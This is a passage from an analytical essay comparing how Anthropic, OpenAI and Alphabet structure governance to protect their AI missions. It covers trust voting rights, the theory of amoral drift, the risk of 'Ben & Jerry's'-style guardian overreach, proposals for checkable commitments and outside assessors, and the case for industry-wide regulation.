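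The trustees' formal power comes from a single share, which pays them nothing and cannot be sold. In 2023 it let them elect one of five directors, a number that would later rise to three, as Morley and colleagues (2023) explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By the time Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the board had seven seats. The trust elects four of them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which draws on the amended registration statement (Form S-1/A).

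Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trustees elect three of the seven directors directly and only nominate a fourth. A board committee that the founders will probably control must agree before that person can join or leave the board. The seven founders also hold 50.1% of the ordinary vote, which lets them choose the other three directors. Neither the trustees nor the founders have a majority without the nominated director.

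Suppose the trustees want to delay a model for six months and the founders do not. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could withhold approval. Anthropic's trustees have no vote on a release, so they would need four directors to agree with them. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trustees could not replace her without the consent of the founders' committee.

It has never been clear how secure the trust is. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees have been able to overrule it by acting together since the listing. The employees vote on such matters through special shares, and their votes are almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity.

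The founders' control could end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The trust would then be much stronger, but perhaps long after the most important decisions had been made.

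In its registration statement, Anthropic told investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). It also warned them that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. These warnings make it harder for an investor to complain later that the mission cost her money, but they don't help anyone harmed in such an incident.

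| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardians of the mission | The Foundation's 11 directors | Five trustees | None |
| Company directors they choose | All | Three of seven, and a fourth with consent | None |
| Can they stop one release? | Yes, through a committee | Only through directors | No |
| Their financial stake | The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company | None | None |
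| Who inside the company can overrule them? | Nobody, on safety | Founders and employees together | Not applicable |

Alphabet's two founders have long held more than half of its votes, so founder control alone does not distinguish Anthropic. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, which required only editing a web page.

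### Does the market wear down every design?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies abandon their social commitments. Suppose a lab has a million shareholders, each with one share worth $100. A buyer offers $120 a share and plans to release a model that the current managers consider unsafe. A typical shareholder would pay $50 to prevent the release. But if her decision has only one chance in 10,000 of determining the outcome, refusing to sell has an expected benefit worth half a cent to her and could cost her $20. She and the other shareholders therefore sell, and managers who foresee this will release the model themselves to keep their jobs.

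*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts this theory to private labs, where employees and suppliers with equity apply the pressure, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's listing has not brought back the original problem of takeovers, because its founders hold 50.1% of the votes and can block any bid. But the company still needs money. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

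Anthropic could afford a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts its proceeds from the listing at about $79 billion. Together these would cover its commitments for the next year three times over, but less than a quarter of its total commitments. With commitments that large, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, no matter who elects its directors.

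Lévesque reaches a similar conclusion by comparing Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. She examines whether their legal forms affect what they do and how outsiders could enforce their missions. She finds that all three follow the market in the end, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She argues this is because AI costs so much that every lab must keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

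The comparison is useful because the three companies have such different corporate forms, but three companies are too few to isolate the effect of form. Anthropic also has different founders from Alphabet, a shorter history and far less income from other businesses. If all three behave alike, form may not matter, or a strong form may be offsetting weak finances.

Each company has loosened a promise that began to hurt its business. Google dropped its pledge on weapons, and OpenAI removed its profit caps. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had promised to pause work on a dangerous model, said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) attributes that change to competition. The drift theory predicts this pattern. But OpenAI's change was harder to make than the others, because it had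 to negotiate with two attorneys general for months and accept 20 commitments. This suggests that a strong legal form can at least make drifting harder.

Some evidence also goes against the theory. In early 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models without restrictions. He kept refusing to allow their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance even when the defence secretary threatened to blacklist the company. In *Beyond Statements*, Menter (2026) credits the Long-Term Benefit Trust with helping to make this possible. She contrasts this with Walmart, Amazon and Meta, which made sweeping promises on racial equity in 2020 with no structure to support them and were withdrawing them by 2024.

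The refusal counts against Lévesque's claim that labs resolve "any" tension in favour of money. It is weaker evidence that the trust works, because Menter does not describe anything the trustees did, and Amodei and the other founders might have refused without them. One of Menter's examples is Dick's Sporting Goods, an ordinary listed company that gave up $150 million in revenue to stop selling assault rifles. Determined managers can evidently sacrifice profit under any legal form. A structure is meant to bind their successors, and nobody has yet seen Anthropic's do that.

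Defenders of the drift theory could reply that the refusal was good for business because it pleased Anthropic's staff and customers. That may be true, but if every apparent sacrifice counts as disguised self-interest, any evidence would fit the theory. A fairer test is whether Anthropic keeps the promise Amodei made on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and not to yield to business or political pressure.

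### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter, of Harvard Law School, worry about the opposite failure. They study "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors and answer to nobody, and call them "agents without principals". Investors can replace an ordinary director who wastes their money, but not a guardian. Nobody can design a useful bonus scheme for her because nobody can measure how much she has benefited humanity. She may therefore do too little, as most critics expect, but she may also do too much.

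Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a separate board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Consumers boycotted Unilever, several American states sold their holdings in it, and its chief executive eventually resigned.

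Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall in Unilever's market value at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, although Ben & Jerry's may not explain all of it. The directors did not get what they wanted either, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for cases in which guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission.

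They see the same double failure in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. It put investors' money at risk, and prominent safety researchers later left to found competitors. By their count, only three companies have ever had such guardians with a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests. The third is Anthropic, which they think has done better so far because a supermajority of stockholders could dismiss its trustees, a power they call a "kill switch".

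The Hershey Company and the drug maker Novo Nordisk also have mission-driven owners, but those owners have little conflict with investors. A trust controls Hershey to pay for a school, so its trustees want the company to make money, as other shareholders do. A foundation controls Novo Nordisk and spends its dividends largely on medical research. OpenAI could have become more like them under its abandoned plan of December 2024. That design works less well for an AI lab, whose product may itself cause harm, because a charity that only collects dividends has no say over the product.

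Two failures are a small sample, and Fried and Reiter say that guardians might work well elsewhere. The paper also discloses that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Because Unilever kept control of Ben & Jerry's operations and finances, and OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft, the guardians in both cases had enough power to start a fight but not to win it. Stronger guardians might have won, though weaker ones might have avoided the fight altogether.

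OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 can be cited as evidence of both drift and Ben & Jerry's risk. In the Harvard Law Review's account, employees and Microsoft overpowered a board that was trying to protect the mission, while in Fried and Reiter's, the board damaged the mission by acting at all. The two criticisms differ more about the future. Drift would bring a series of small concessions, each with a plausible excuse, whereas Ben & Jerry's risk would bring years of calm and then a rupture.

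Little has happened since 2023 to show whether the drift theory or Fried and Reiter's view is right. Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that OpenAI's current directors will cause another crisis soon, and think they may be tempted to put profit first. A better test would come if a guardian blocked a very profitable model for a year. If staff and investors forced her out, that would support the drift theory. If she prevailed but the researchers took the model to a less careful lab, Fried and Reiter would look right.

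Anthropic's listing complicates the case for the kill switch. If thezvi has read the filing correctly, only the founders and employees can now overrule the trustees, and public shareholders could not do so even if they all voted together. The switch would protect investors only when the founders agreed with them. It would also give much of the power to override the trustees to employees, who are the greatest danger according to the drift theory. Employees' votes depend on what they have pledged to charity, but a higher share price makes those pledges worth more, so pledging doesn't remove the temptation to put the share price first.

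### The promise to stop and assist

A change to any of these designs could help by making humanity's interest easier to identify or by giving someone the power to act on it. Narrower promises mainly make the interest easier to identify. A trustee who must "do what is best for the child" can defend almost any decision, but it is easy to check whether a trustee who must pay the school fees by 1 September has paid them.

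The Charter already partly does this by committing OpenAI to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI and start assisting it. Suppose OpenAI had to decide today whether that commitment applies to Anthropic. In November thezvi judged that Anthropic had "the clearly best offering", at least for now, and described its core business plan as using AI to build better AI. Anthropic's certified purpose is close to OpenAI's mission, so it has a fair claim to be "value-aligned". But OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is not close to AGI, or that it stopped being "safety-conscious" when it weakened its promise to pause. Nobody could prove OpenAI wrong, and OpenAI would lose a great deal of money if it conceded that the commitment applies.

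A checkable version would take those judgements away from OpenAI:

1. Each year, five assessors whom OpenAI did not choose would estimate the chance that a named rival will build AGI within two years.
2. The promise would apply if the middle estimate was above 50% and the rival met a published safety list, such as admitting outside inspectors and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours.
3. Within 30 days, OpenAI would stop training any model that used more computing power than its largest existing one, and would give the rival its safety research.
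4. The promise would be part of OpenAI's agreement with California, so that the attorney general could enforce it.

If the assessors' estimates were 30%, 45%, 55%, 60% and 80%, the middle one would be 55% and OpenAI would have to stop, even if its own managers put the chance at 40%.

This version also has problems. A rival could exaggerate its progress to make OpenAI stand down, so the assessors would need access to both companies. Competition law could forbid two rivals from agreeing that one will stop competing, so they might need a government's permission. The assessors could also be wrong about the rival's safety. Even if they were right, one lab would be left without a close competitor, which would be hard to reconcile with the Charter's other promise to avoid concentrating power.

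The promise would still settle whether OpenAI should keep racing in that situation, which the mission leaves open. It would not help the board choose a price or weigh a patient's interests against a translator's. Labs could make other promises checkable in the same way. Amodei's "as long as is necessary", for instance, would mean more if Anthropic named the tests a model must pass and someone outside the company to judge whether it has passed.

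### Who does the guarding?

Only two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors are not on the company's board. If six were not on it, a majority could review a launch without having already approved it as good for the business. Anthropic's design goes further, since its trustees are a separate body. The Harvard Law Review chapter cites research on foundation-owned companies, mostly in Europe, that supports some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers. The research also suggests that these companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees probably won't, because they serve one-year terms and two of the original five had already left without replacement when the chapter went to press.

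Separation therefore leaves someone freer to act, but it doesn't make humanity's interest easier to see and may make it harder. A director who never attends the company's meetings depends on what its managers choose to tell her, so she needs her own staff. If the Foundation's safety committee hired 20 specialists at $500,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of what the Foundation has pledged in grants.

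Outside assessors can do some of the same work for every lab. Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators, according to thezvi. What they achieve will depend on who can dismiss them and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. Like the UN's scientific panel, they could narrow disagreements about how dangerous a model is, but not settle how much danger humanity should accept. They can only advise unless a committee or regulator must act on their findings.

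### More people who can sue or vote

Very few people can enforce OpenAI's mission in court, and the same is true of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries, so its creator must name someone who can enforce it. Anthropic gave this right to itself and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The Harvard Law Review chapter points out that stockholders may sue trustees who damage the company, but presumably won't sue trustees who allow something unsafe and profitable.

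Anthropic could fix this by amending the trust to name an independent enforcer, such as a retired judge with a fixed budget, whose only job would be to sue if the trustees neglected the purpose. OpenAI could give a public-interest group a similar right through a contract with its Foundation. Either change would add enforcement power where there is little now, but a court would still have to decide whether a release "benefits humanity", and would probably defer to the directors. Wider standing would be much more useful if the labs also made narrow promises, such as reporting incidents within 72 hours, because a court can easily tell whether a lab has kept them.

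A lab could also give seats to people the public selects. Suppose an independent body drew 200 people by lot from the whole world, and this group chose one of Anthropic's five trustees. About 35 of the 200 would come from India, 35 from China and eight from the United States. Their trustee could not outvote the other four, but she would see the same documents and could ask why a model had launched in 12 languages and not in Swahili.

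This goes further than the consultations that labs have held so far, because the person the participants choose would have a vote. The trustees would also know more about what people want. But 200 people cannot consent for eight billion, so she would not have a mandate from humanity, and she might become another guardian who answers to nobody. The assembly could reduce that risk by meeting every two years to decide whether to keep her.

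### Changing what people are paid for

The repairs discussed so far do not change employees' incentives, although employees decided the outcome in 2023. The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests paying them partly in performance shares, so that they receive more stock after three years if the lab meets its safety goals and less if it has accidents. The chapter acknowledges that such goals are hard to measure and that some harms may take decades to appear. Performance shares would also give employees a reason not to record accidents, because each recorded accident would reduce their pay.

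The chapter also considers low-interest loans from lenders who care about the mission. The loans would turn into shares if the founders abandoned it. According to thezvi, Anthropic's junior debt pays around 8.5%. A lab that could borrow $10 billion at 2% instead would save $650 million a year, and betraying the mission would dilute everyone's shares. The main obstacle is finding the lenders, since few investors will give up that much income for a good cause. A contract would also have to define what counts as abandoning the mission, so the loans would depend on narrower promises too.

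### Law in place of private duty

Both sets of critics recognise that there is a limit to what reforming a single company can achieve. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two labs will do little for society, because companies without guardians will take the opportunities that guarded ones give up.

Suppose each of five labs has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 4.9%. If one lab's guardians stop its dangerous work completely, this combined risk falls to 3.9%. But if its customers and engineers move to the other four labs, raising the risk at each to 1.25%, the combined risk returns to 4.9%. A law that halved the original risk at all five labs would reduce the combined risk to about 2.5%.

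The numbers are invented, and a careful lab can help in ways they leave out, such as by showing that a safety measure is affordable. But Anthropic appears to accept the basic point. On thezvi's reading of the registration statement, the company won't slow down alone and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. That position is reasonable, but it makes the company's private duty depend on what its competitors do.

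One strength of regulation is the power it gives overseers. An inspector with legal authority can enter a lab over its founders' objections, and even a supermajority of shareholders cannot dismiss her. The Harvard Law Review chapter concludes that citizens who think AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private arrangements. Menter is much more hopeful about corporate structure but also says it cannot replace government action.

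A law does not make humanity's interest much easier to identify, because legislators would have to settle the same disputes about risk and future people as a lab's directors. Legislators would at least do this in public, and voters could replace them. But those voters live in one country, so the nurse in Nairobi would still have no say. Governments could give her some protection by agreeing on common rules, although the seabed treaty shows how much the effect of such rules depends on whether the country with the leading companies joins.

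Legislators can also leave some decisions to the labs. A law might require every lab to admit inspectors, report escapes and pass certain tests before a release, without deciding which languages a model should support or how a foundation should spend its money. Directors would still need a purpose to guide those choices. Because the law would apply to every lab, a lab that wanted to wait for the tests could do so without losing customers to a rival that skipped them.
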